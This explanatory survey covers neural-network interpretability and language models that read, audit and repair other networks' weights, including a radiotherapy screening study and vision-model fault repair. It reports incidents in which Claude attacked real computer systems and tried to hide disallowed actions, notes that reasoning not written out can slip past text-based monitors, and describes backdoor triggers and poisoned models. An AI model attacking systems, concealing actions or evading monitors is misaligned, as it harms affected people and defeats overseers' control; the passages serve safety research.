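Wang and colleagues attributed the harmful behaviour to a direction rather than a neuron because many researchers believe that single neurons are the wrong parts to examine. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them in superposition, spreading each concept over several neurons that also help represent other concepts.

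*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the concepts are directions spaced evenly around a circle, with "dog" at (1, 0), then "apple" is at (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" is at (−0.81, 0.59). A concept's score, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of the two neurons' activations, each multiplied by the concept's number for that neuron. If only "dog" is active, "dog" scores 1 and "apple" scores 0.31, so the network can distinguish them.

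If "dog" and "heart" are both active, their activations add up to (0.19, 0.59). "Dog" and "heart" then score only 0.19 each, while "apple" scores 0.62, although no apple is present. Superposition therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

It also makes the cause of an error harder to find. The first neuron helps represent all five concepts, so switching it off to remove "dog" would disturb the other four. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover the five directions so that they can change one without changing the rest.

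A neuron that responds to several concepts is not proof of superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the two neurons represent only two concepts, with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere.

### Whether most neurons have one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had earlier helped to make the case for it. One of the best-known examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also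 responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

Cammarata then examined Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he judged these two sides, or poles, separately. In his preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

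He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". If he is right, a neuron's functions are connected in an understandable way, and researchers can study neurons without first training an autoencoder.

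In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blog thezvi warns that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the earlier figure came from GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. Newer tools had therefore made a large difference, though his standard for what counts as one main meaning may also have changed.

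Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single job too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one job or several depends partly on how much the weak responses count.

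Nanda's other objection, which bears more directly on repair, is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may have another role in combination with other neurons. In the Hindustan Times report, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Someone who knew only the neuron's main role would have no reason to blame it for the plan.

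### Readable neurons in large numbers

Even if most neurons are readable, a single prediction may depend on too many of them for anyone to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. The test kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and allowed the model's prediction error to rise by at most 2.9%, a limit taken from Goodfire's follow-up paper.

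| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The larger model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smaller one to keep its predictions accurate in general, though they make up a smaller share of its total. Correcting one particular error may require changing far fewer neurons, as it did for Gemma 4's repetition loops. The study does not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

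Other results partly support studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that descriptions built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace the causes of a model's behaviour. If neurons work as well, researchers can avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces by approximating the network.

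The results may also depend on a model's design. Cammarata found mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones roughly similar, but *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee) found that neurons inside experts consistently responded to fewer unrelated concepts. This difference may partly come from how the router sorts tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that grouping similar tokens with a simple program made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did.

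### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had traditionally tried to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they work together. The team now gives priority instead to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

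Anthropic's team wants monitors that examine activations directly, partly because people can learn less from what the newest models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss the cause of a bad action.

The team also investigates incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions it was not allowed to take. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the situation influenced its decision. Finding this out does not require a complete account of the network, which has proved difficult to produce. Researchers have made more progress with methods that translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these methods, but the team does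 not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

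## A radiotherapy screening network audited against its written rules

The rules for when a hospital should send a radiotherapy request to an expert fit in a few lines. A neural network that learns those rules from examples may learn something slightly different, and ordinary tests may not reveal the difference. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks on four such rules and planted flaws in most of them. They then gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the rules and each network's weights. The model had to identify which rule the network broke and repair the network, without running it or any other program.

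Their study is an early use of weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and edits them without gradient training.

### The MIT report

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term on 2 November 2026, in a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra identified the game a small network had learned to play using only the network's raw weights. It also repaired a network that had failed every attempt to control a simulated car, by changing 6,073 of its 171,664 weights (3.5%).

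Their best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that got stuck in loops, like the Gemma 4 models. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of its first 96 answers to maths problems ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. For this task, Astra could run Python code and had up to 50 rounds of trials on practice problems. It traced the loops to a direction that the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19 added to the activations, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total.

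| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (easier maths problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The edit removed an obstacle but did not teach the model mathematics. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic who says the gain for Qwen shrinks sharply under other settings for choosing each token.

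Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not take part, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did similar work.

### Rules written as weights

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, spent three days repeating and extending the MIT experiments. In one, Astra had to write, in a single reply and without tools, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle returns a ball. The MIT network had scored 517, and the institute's three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307. Networks that Astra wrote for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game averaged 515, while its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on those versions. Astra was therefore working from the game's code rather than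 recalling a network it had seen.

Only 815 weights in the MIT network were nonzero. The researchers asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the network, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. KBANN had also turned rules into weights, but it used rules supplied by people rather than working out its own strategy as Astra did.

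Astra did much worse when there was no obvious set of rules to write. Its networks for reading handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and ordinary training gives 96.7%.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, had three language models design networks for answering science questions. All three wrote a table of facts, such as that hollow bones help birds fly, and a fixed procedure for looking them up. In Opus 5.5's networks, deleting one fact changed about one answer in 3,530, so a wrong entry would be easy to find and correct. But the first of these networks scored only 50.8%, compared with 82.1% for a conventionally trained version of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

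### What weight reading misses

A network trained by gradient descent is harder to read. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Opus 5.5 twelve sets of weights each. Both named the right game for all twelve, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Most of the information came from the first layer, where each input stood for one kind of object at one place on a grid. If that kind of object never appeared there during training, the input's weights received no gradient and stayed small. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore showed roughly where each kind of object appeared in the game.

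The map does not show how the game works. Given a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. The network had learned to stand on a hole and hit the mole.

A language model may also fill gaps from memory. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures that Arachne's developers also used. Opus 5.5 correctly found that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups but named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted.

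Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a poisoned language model from its weights. The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever their input contained a certain keyword. Astra picked the right one of two models in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came from extra training afterwards. Astra never identified the keyword or described what the poison did.

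### A benchmark for repairs

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, collected 42 tasks to test these abilities more systematically. A repair receives the score

gain × e^(−2.23d) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

where gain is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, d is the loss in other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets it uses. A repair that achieves 80% of the possible gain, costs 10% of other abilities and uses both budgets fully scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

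| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible repairs | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Both models were much better at writing a new network than at repairing an existing one. The Claude models were about as good as random guessing at recognising impossible repairs, which need knowledge the network never had. The scores are lower bounds because the benchmark gives zero to any run it flags for possible cheating until someone reviews it, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs. It flagged 11 of the 77 Opus runs.

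### Four rules for a planning request

Nusrat and Nusrat's networks dealt with requests to plan radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Each request gives a dose goal for the target, the region that doctors want to irradiate, and limits for nearby parts of the body. The unit of dose is the gray (Gy). If no plan can meet all the goals, the network should send the request to an expert. Otherwise the request goes to automated planning. The written protocol says to escalate if at least one of these rules applies:

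- **A:** The coverage goal, the dose that 95% of the target must receive, is higher than the cap on the hottest spot.
- **B:** More than 0.1 cc of jawbone has to receive the coverage dose, and that dose is above the limit for the jaw.
- **C:** The limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- **D:** The request refers to a body structure that is missing from the patient's data.

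Rule B is the most complicated. Suppose a 150 cc target contains 15.3 cc of jawbone. Up to 5% of the target, or 7.5 cc, may receive less than the coverage dose, so at least 7.8 cc of jawbone must receive at least that dose. If the coverage dose is 66.5 Gy and the limit for the jaw is 53.1 Gy, no plan can satisfy both.

The main networks had eight inputs, two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and one output, with 433 parameters each. The researchers planted flaws by changing the training examples. To hide rule B, for example, they made every training request that broke rule B also break rule A. A network could then get every training case right without checking the jaw. It would also pass any test with the same pattern, but it would send the request above to automated planning if the hot-spot cap was acceptable. The three networks trained this way missed every request that broke only rule B.

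The researchers hid rules A, C and D in the same way, each behind one of the others. A fifth flaw shifted the threshold in rule C, so the network escalated only when the cord limit was more than 3 Gy too low. With the sixth, a hidden trigger, the network learned to ignore a missing structure if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc. There were three networks with each flaw and three healthy ones. In the terms used for rule bases, all 18 flawed networks were overly specific, because they failed to escalate requests that they should have.

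### How a silenced rule appears in the weights

If a network can get the right answers without rule B, training does little to strengthen the first-layer weights on the inputs that only rule B uses. We can measure how weak these weights are with the column norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights leaving an input. For example, in a layer with three units, if the weights from rule B's jaw limit are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, the norm is 0.3. If the weights from rule C's cord limit are 2, −1 and 2, the norm is 3, so rule B is more likely than rule C to be the silenced rule.

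A shifted threshold leaves strong weights but changes the point at which a unit switches on. Consider a unit with weight w on the cord floor (the lowest dose the anatomy allows), −w on the cord limit, and bias b, which here is added to the sum. The network subtracts 50 from both doses and divides by 10, so the unit's sum is

w · (floor − limit) / 10 + b

The unit switches on when this is above zero, meaning the limit is more than −10b/w Gy below the floor. If w is 2 and b is −0.54, it switches on at 2.7 Gy. Setting b to 0 moves that point to 0 Gy, so changing one number can repair the threshold. In the networks with the shifted threshold, the first such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In all the other networks that had such a unit, the first one switched on at 0.03 Gy or less.

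### What the language model found

Opus 5.5 received the same instructions for every network. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe any kind of request where it did not, and correct the network with as few changes as possible. The researchers then tested its claims and repairs on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted flaw | Networks where it named the broken rule | Parameters changed | Correct decisions broken |
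|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A hidden | 3 of 3 | 3, 3, 39 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule B hidden | 3 of 3 | 21, 24, 53 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule C hidden | 3 of 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule D hidden | 3 of 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 18, 0 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1,181, 0, 0 |

It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters.

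Opus 5.5 needed the weights to do this. When the researchers asked it to guess from the protocol alone, it chose rule B all three times, probably because that rule is the most complicated. It also predicted that the network would escalate too many requests, which is the opposite of the actual error. With the weights, it identified rules A, C and D in all nine networks where they were hidden, and described the error in rule B correctly.

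However, someone who knew which kind of flaw to look for could have found the same 15 hidden rules and shifted thresholds without a language model. The column norm identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks that had one, including some from other parts of the study, and the switch-on point identified all three shifted thresholds. Neither measure found a trigger. The researchers chose these measures knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Opus 5.5 had to decide what to check.

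Testing detected flaws even better. The researchers wrote the protocol as code and compared its decisions with those of all 21 networks on 399,528 requests, which took 0.4 seconds. The healthy networks made at most 3 errors, those with a trigger made 354 to 473, and the rest made more than 10,000. Without the weights or the coded protocol, Opus 5.5 found the hidden rules and the shifted threshold, in one network with each flaw, by choosing up to 150 test requests itself. This took two to three minutes, while reading the weights took up to tens of minutes.

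### Small repairs and large weights

To correct a shifted threshold, Opus 5.5 changed only the biases of one to three units. To restore rule D, it made one existing unit respond strongly to a missing structure. The other hidden rules needed new parts. In an early network where rule B was hidden, Opus 5.5 took two first-layer units that were almost never active and made each check one of the rule's two conditions. It then made an idle second-layer unit switch on only if both conditions held. This is more like adding a missing rule to a rule base than correcting a faulty one.

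Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that language models editing other language models sometimes also put new behaviour into nearly silent units. Those edits were about as accurate as fine-tuning on the same examples, but did worse on reworded prompts.

Nusrat and Nusrat compared the repairs with two kinds of fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests. One was quick, and the other repeated the networks' original training schedule.

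| Method | Flawed networks repaired | Parameters changed, of 433 | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 | None in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Quick fine-tuning | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
| Fine-tuning on the original schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Fine-tuning took at most about three seconds and also removed the triggers. It had the advantage of training on the cases that the flawed networks had never seen, but such examples are easy to generate from the protocol. The reason to prefer the smaller repair is that a physicist can check the three changed numbers and know that the rest of the network is unchanged.

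To see how much of the success came from the diagnosis, the researchers wrote a short script that was given the broken rule and added a detector for it. The script repaired all 18 networks but broke correct decisions in six of them, up to 5,074 in one. Knowing the broken rule was therefore enough to remove the error, but sometimes the repair introduced new ones. Random edits of the same number and size as the language model's left an average error of 51% on the requests affected by the flaw, so the choice of weights mattered.

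The researchers could not reproduce these repairs with gradient training when they trained only the units that Opus 5.5 had edited in the early networks. A ReLU unit passes back no gradient when it outputs zero, so training could not adjust the nearly inactive units.

Some of the edits made the network unsafe to run in a 16-bit format, which computers often use to save time. The largest number in the standard version of that format is 65,504, but Opus 5.5 used weights as large as 20 million, which make a unit act almost like an on/off switch. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the researchers tested it in this format, including two of the three repairs to rule B in the table. In nearly all these cases the score became undefined. An undefined score is not above zero, so the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed an expert.

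### Clearing a healthy network

A hospital would also need to know when a network has no flaw. Opus 5.5 examined five networks without flaws, and the researchers forced a verdict if it ran out of time or output. It cleared only two without being forced. When forced, it cleared a third but called its reading tentative, and it reported a nonexistent flaw in a fourth. Its "repair" of the fourth changed two parameters and made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

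One broken unit can be enough to show that a network is faulty, but clearing a network requires ruling out errors across the whole range of requests. The test conditions may have made healthy networks even harder to clear, because a safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks but only one of the 23 audits of networks with a hidden rule or shifted threshold.

Hidden triggers cause a similar difficulty. Opus 5.5 found one of the three triggers. It declared another network sound, and when forced to give an answer for the third, it blamed rule B. The resulting edit left the trigger in place and caused 1,181 missed escalations. Cryptographers have shown that someone can build a trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal, so even a much better auditor could not guarantee that a network has none.

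An audit that finds one flaw can still miss others. Four early networks with rule B hidden in them also had a fault that nobody had planted. They missed about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus 5.5 found and repaired rule B in all four networks but did not report the second fault.

### Beyond 433 parameters

Opus 5.5 also repaired four larger networks, with up to 4,801 parameters, in which rule B was hidden. These audits took 4.5 to 7 minutes, compared with 15 to 26 minutes for the smaller networks with the same flaw. But the column norm revealed the hidden rule in all four networks, so the audits do not show that Opus 5.5 could find a subtler fault.

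For networks this small, formal methods would probably do better. The protocol is exact, so a verification program could either prove that a network follows it or find a request where the network breaks it. Methods like Sotoudeh and Thakur's could then search for the smallest repair. Nusrat and Nusrat did not make that comparison, and they note that a few lines of code could screen these requests perfectly without a network. The networks stand in for medical models whose correct behaviour nobody can write down so exactly, but an auditor of such a model would not have four precise rules to check it against.

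Network size is another obstacle. Printing the weights takes about ten characters per parameter, and networks that outline organs on medical scans have millions of parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat expect that a language model would need calculation tools and test cases to audit a network that large.

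## Repairing vision models without being told what is wrong

In the radiotherapy study, Opus 5.5 had a written protocol to compare each network with. Other studies of weight-space programming start from a failure that someone has already identified. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) picked five recurring failures of robot-control models, such as a gripper that hovers above a bell without pressing it. Opus 5.5 then wrote corrections into the weights, and three of the five worked in new scenes.

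In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 5.5 less help. It received an image model that might be faulty and had to decide whether anything was wrong, identify the cause and undo it by changing the weights.

### Faults that cause no error message

Li and colleagues studied faults that arise when engineers move a trained model into a new software system. The new system may prepare images differently, store the weights in the wrong order or misread the model's outputs. The model still runs, so nothing warns the engineers.

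*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes such faults in real products. Some classifiers take brightness values from −1 to 1 and others from 0 to 1. With the wrong range, the model in effect receives a washed-out picture and makes more mistakes. The paper's tool runs the same images through the deployed model and a correct version, then compares the two layer by layer. Li and colleagues assumed that no correct version was available.

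They planted faults in four public models: two classifiers (ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer), a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, and a detection model, which draws boxes around objects. The agent could read all the weights, but it could not use gradients or look up the original weights. It could run the model only 50 times, on at most 200 images each time (500 for the classifiers). Some of the images came with correct answers. In the first of eight rounds, they told the agent that a fault existed. In the other seven, they told it that there might be none, one or several.

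Li and colleagues scored each repair on images the agent had not seen:

recovery = (edited score − faulty score) / (fault-free score − faulty score)

If a model scores 80% without the fault, 50% with it and 77% after the edit, its recovery is 27 / 30, or 0.9. A model counted as repaired if its recovery was at least 0.8.

### Which faults can be undone

Some faults, such as flipping a kernel, can be reversed by applying them again. A kernel is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides over an image, multiplying each weight by the value beneath it and adding the results. According to the guide *Converting convolution kernels from Theano to TensorFlow and vice versa*, the software libraries Theano and TensorFlow apply kernels differently. Moving a model between them therefore requires flipping each kernel both vertically and horizontally.

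Suppose a kernel has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Flipping it gives the rows (4, 3) and (2, 1). On an image patch with the rows (5, 1) and (0, 2), the two kernels give different results:

- Original: 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 15
- Flipped: 5 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 25

Flipping the kernel again restores the original, so TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.convert_all_kernels_in_model*, which does this conversion, works in both directions. The agent had to submit its repair as numbers to add to the stored weights, here (−3, −1) and (1, 3). Swapped layers, or box coordinates in the order (y, x) instead of (x, y), can also be repaired by swapping them back, so once the agent has identified and located any of these faults, the repair is clear.

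The agent can often correct for a fault in the incoming images by changing the first layer's weights and biases. Suppose a unit computes 3x + 2, but the new system inverts the brightness and sends x′ = 1 − x. Since 3(1 − x′) + 2 = −3x′ + 5, changing the weight to −3 and the bias to 5 gives the right result from the inverted image. If colour channels are swapped, the agent can swap the first layer's weights for those channels.

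A permutation is harder to repair. If a converter shuffles the 256 channels (grids of activations) that enter a layer, an exact repair exists, but the agent has to find the right one of about 10⁵⁰⁷ orders. It must use statistics of the weights or activations to match each set of weights to its channel. Channels with similar statistics are easy to confuse, and each mistake leaves part of the fault in place.

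Other faults destroy information. Many vision models have normalisation layers, which rescale activations using averages and variances stored during training. If a converter resets the averages to 0 and the variances to 1, the agent can estimate them again from new images, but the originals came from the training images. All three agents that faced this fault in the detector diagnosed it correctly, but their recovery was only 0.59 to 0.72.

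### How the agent found the faults

The stored statistics were also the agent's most useful clue. They record what each layer's activations looked like in training, so the agent could run the model on new images and look for the first layer whose activations differed from the record. It detected every faulty version of ResNet-50 and the segmentation model, even when the fault lowered performance by only about one percentage point.

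Sometimes the agents could find the fault from the weights alone. In one case, Li and colleagues added 6 to the detector's bias for "background", which made it miss objects. Two of the three agents noticed that the biases for all the classes added up to 6.03, when they should have added up to about zero. During training, the derivative of the error with respect to each class's bias is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second class is correct, the derivatives are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3, which add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the biases where it started, near zero. The two agents subtracted the excess, which restored the detector completely.

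Li and colleagues also tried to remove the main clue. They flipped the kernels in six layers of the segmentation model, then recalculated all the stored statistics to match the faulty model. They expected at most one of three repair attempts to succeed, but all three did. The agents detected that the pattern of large and small weights in these kernels was reversed compared with other parts of the network. These repairs took 47 or 48 of the 50 permitted runs, compared with a median of between 4 and 11 in most rounds.

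### Results over 183 runs

| Round | Faulty models repaired | Faults missed entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told a fault exists | 41 of 42 | 1 |
| Classification, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 |
| Vision Transformer, with and without extra statistics | 12 of 24 | 4 |
| Segmentation, first round | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 |
| Detection | 7 of 15 | 3 |
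| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| Segmentation, new kinds of fault | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 |

The agent edited none of the fault-free models in the other 21 runs. This is a better record than Opus 5.5 had with healthy radiotherapy networks, but here it could run the model and test its edits. No edit to a faulty model lowered its score by more than 0.03 points. Fine-tuning on the labelled images reduced the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points.

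The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, 8 of the 25 where it was partly correct, and none of the 13 where it was wrong. The successes after correct diagnoses are stronger evidence that diagnosis was the main difficulty than the failures after wrong ones, because in 12 of those 13 runs the agent had found no fault and so had nothing to repair. Most of the nine failures after a correct diagnosis involved permutations or lost statistics, where knowing the cause does not supply the missing order or numbers. A language model with the answer key judged the diagnoses before seeing the scores, and a second language model agreed on 154 of the 156 it checked.

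The agent might have remembered the public models' weights. Ahmed had found that Opus 5.5 relies on familiar data sets when it reads weights, even describing a network trained on satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the segmentation model and rearranged its internal channels without changing what it computed. The agent repaired 8 of 9 faulty versions of this unpublished model. It could not have remembered these weights, though it may still have used general knowledge of what such networks look like.

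### Whether a script could do the same

Li and colleagues prepared a set of simple repair scripts before running the agent. The agent did no better than the best combination of scripts on faults the scripts covered, such as swapped colour channels in the classifiers. It did better on faults they did not cover, such as flipped kernels in ResNet-50, where its median recovery was 1.00, compared with 0.18 for the scripts and 0.33 for fine-tuning.

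After the main rounds, the researchers used what they knew about the faults and how the agents had solved them to write a stronger script. The script finds the layers whose activations differ most from the stored statistics, then tries a list of repairs there, such as flipping the kernels or exchanging two blocks of layers. It keeps a repair only if the score improves on both halves of the labelled images, and it can repeat the search twice for further faults.

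On the same 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, this script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. Neither edited a fault-free model. The script also repaired a detector that an agent had failed to repair. Six of the detector's layers had flipped kernels, and the agent ran the model 36 times without finding them. The script succeeded because its list included "flip every kernel in this part of the network".

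Li and colleagues then created five kinds of fault not on the list and tested each on three versions of the segmentation model. The agent repaired all 15 models, usually after about four runs, and the unchanged script repaired 4.

| New fault | Clue the agent found | Script's recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's weights have the wrong sign | The average activation was the negative of the stored one | 0.84 to 0.96 |
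| Kernels shifted by one position | The largest weights were off-centre | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Channels in reverse order | They no longer matched the layer before | 0.00 to 0.41 |
| Three pairs of classes exchanged | A second, unused output layer had them in a different order | 0.00 |
| Normalisation weights and biases exchanged | Most of the weights were negative | 0.20 to 0.90 |

The researchers chose these faults knowing that the script did not cover them, and five more items on its list would have let it repair them all. The comparison therefore does not show that diagnosis requires a language model. It does show the agent working out suitable checks from the evidence, whereas a script covers only faults that someone has anticipated. The two can be combined by adding the agent's solution to an unfamiliar fault to the script's list. Li and colleagues recommend that engineers who still have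 the original model first compare it with the deployed one, which usually locates a conversion error directly.

### Why some repairs failed

Permutations caused many of the partial repairs. In the segmentation model, all three agents found the layer with the shuffled channels, but only one restored the order. The other two switched off the damaged part of the network, which recovered less than 30% of the lost score.

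The agents also tended to stop after finding one fault. Some models had both a permuted layer and a single flipped kernel elsewhere. Two of the three agents working on ResNet-50 found both faults, but none of the nine on the Vision Transformer or the three on the segmentation model found the flipped kernel. The segmentation agents blamed the remaining loss on the images. Reiter's method for logical systems avoids this mistake by requiring a diagnosis to account for every conflict, but a small drop in accuracy does not show how many faults caused it.

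All 12 missed faults were in models without a reliable record of normal activity. Nine were in the Vision Transformer, which does not store the statistics that ResNet-50 does. To test whether the lack of a record explained the misses, Li and colleagues gave some agents activation statistics from a fault-free copy of the model. These agents repaired 8 of 12 faulty models and missed none, while agents without the statistics repaired 4 of 12 and missed 4. Three scripts given the same statistics repaired none of the 12. A simple program using the statistics flagged every faulty model, but it also flagged one of the three fault-free ones.

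The other three misses were in the detector, which does store statistics, but they do not describe its own activations. Recalculating them lowers the fault-free detector's score from 0.38 to about 0.12. In two cases, a flipped layer had lowered the score by 5 and 9 points. The agents found no break in the statistics, judged that the lower score on 200 images could be due to chance, and reported no fault after five and three runs. Li and colleagues think the misleading statistics caused these failures but, unlike with the Vision Transformer, did not test this.

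All the planted faults were clean, regular changes, and the researchers ran each case only once. Real deployments can fail in messier ways, so the overall repair rate may not apply to them.

### A language model that repaired a copy of itself

Random damage has no regular pattern to reverse. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could repair such damage in a copy of itself. They used Qwen3.5 27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. In one of its 64 layers, they replaced eight rows of the MLP block's output table with random numbers about 200 times as large as the usual weights. The damaged copy solved none of its math test problems.

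The undamaged model diagnosed the copy after being told that some of its values were corrupted, but not which ones or how. It could read and run the copy but never read its own undamaged weights. Because activations grew sharply from layer to layer, it first treated the earliest layers as the likely source of the fault, but editing them did not help. It then compared the largest weight with the median in each output table it checked. In layer 30's table, which the researchers had damaged, the largest weight was 1,397 times the median, compared with at most about 162 times in the others.

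The model's repair was to cap every weight at 15 times the median, both in that table and in 19 others that it also suspected. Fan and colleagues tested the result on 200 new problems:

| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| After the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| With only the layer 30 table capped | 55.0% |
| With only the other 19 tables capped | 0.5% |

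The model had found the right table, but its unnecessary changes to the others lowered the score by 22 percentage points. It also did not recover the original weights. The capped values in the damaged rows were still essentially random, but too small to do much harm. The repair still helped on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six sets of questions about images, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, about 83% of the undamaged model's.

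Smaller models from the same family failed with the same tools. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models submitted edits that left their copies at 0%. Each size had only one attempt at this task, so the results are limited evidence about how the ability depends on size.

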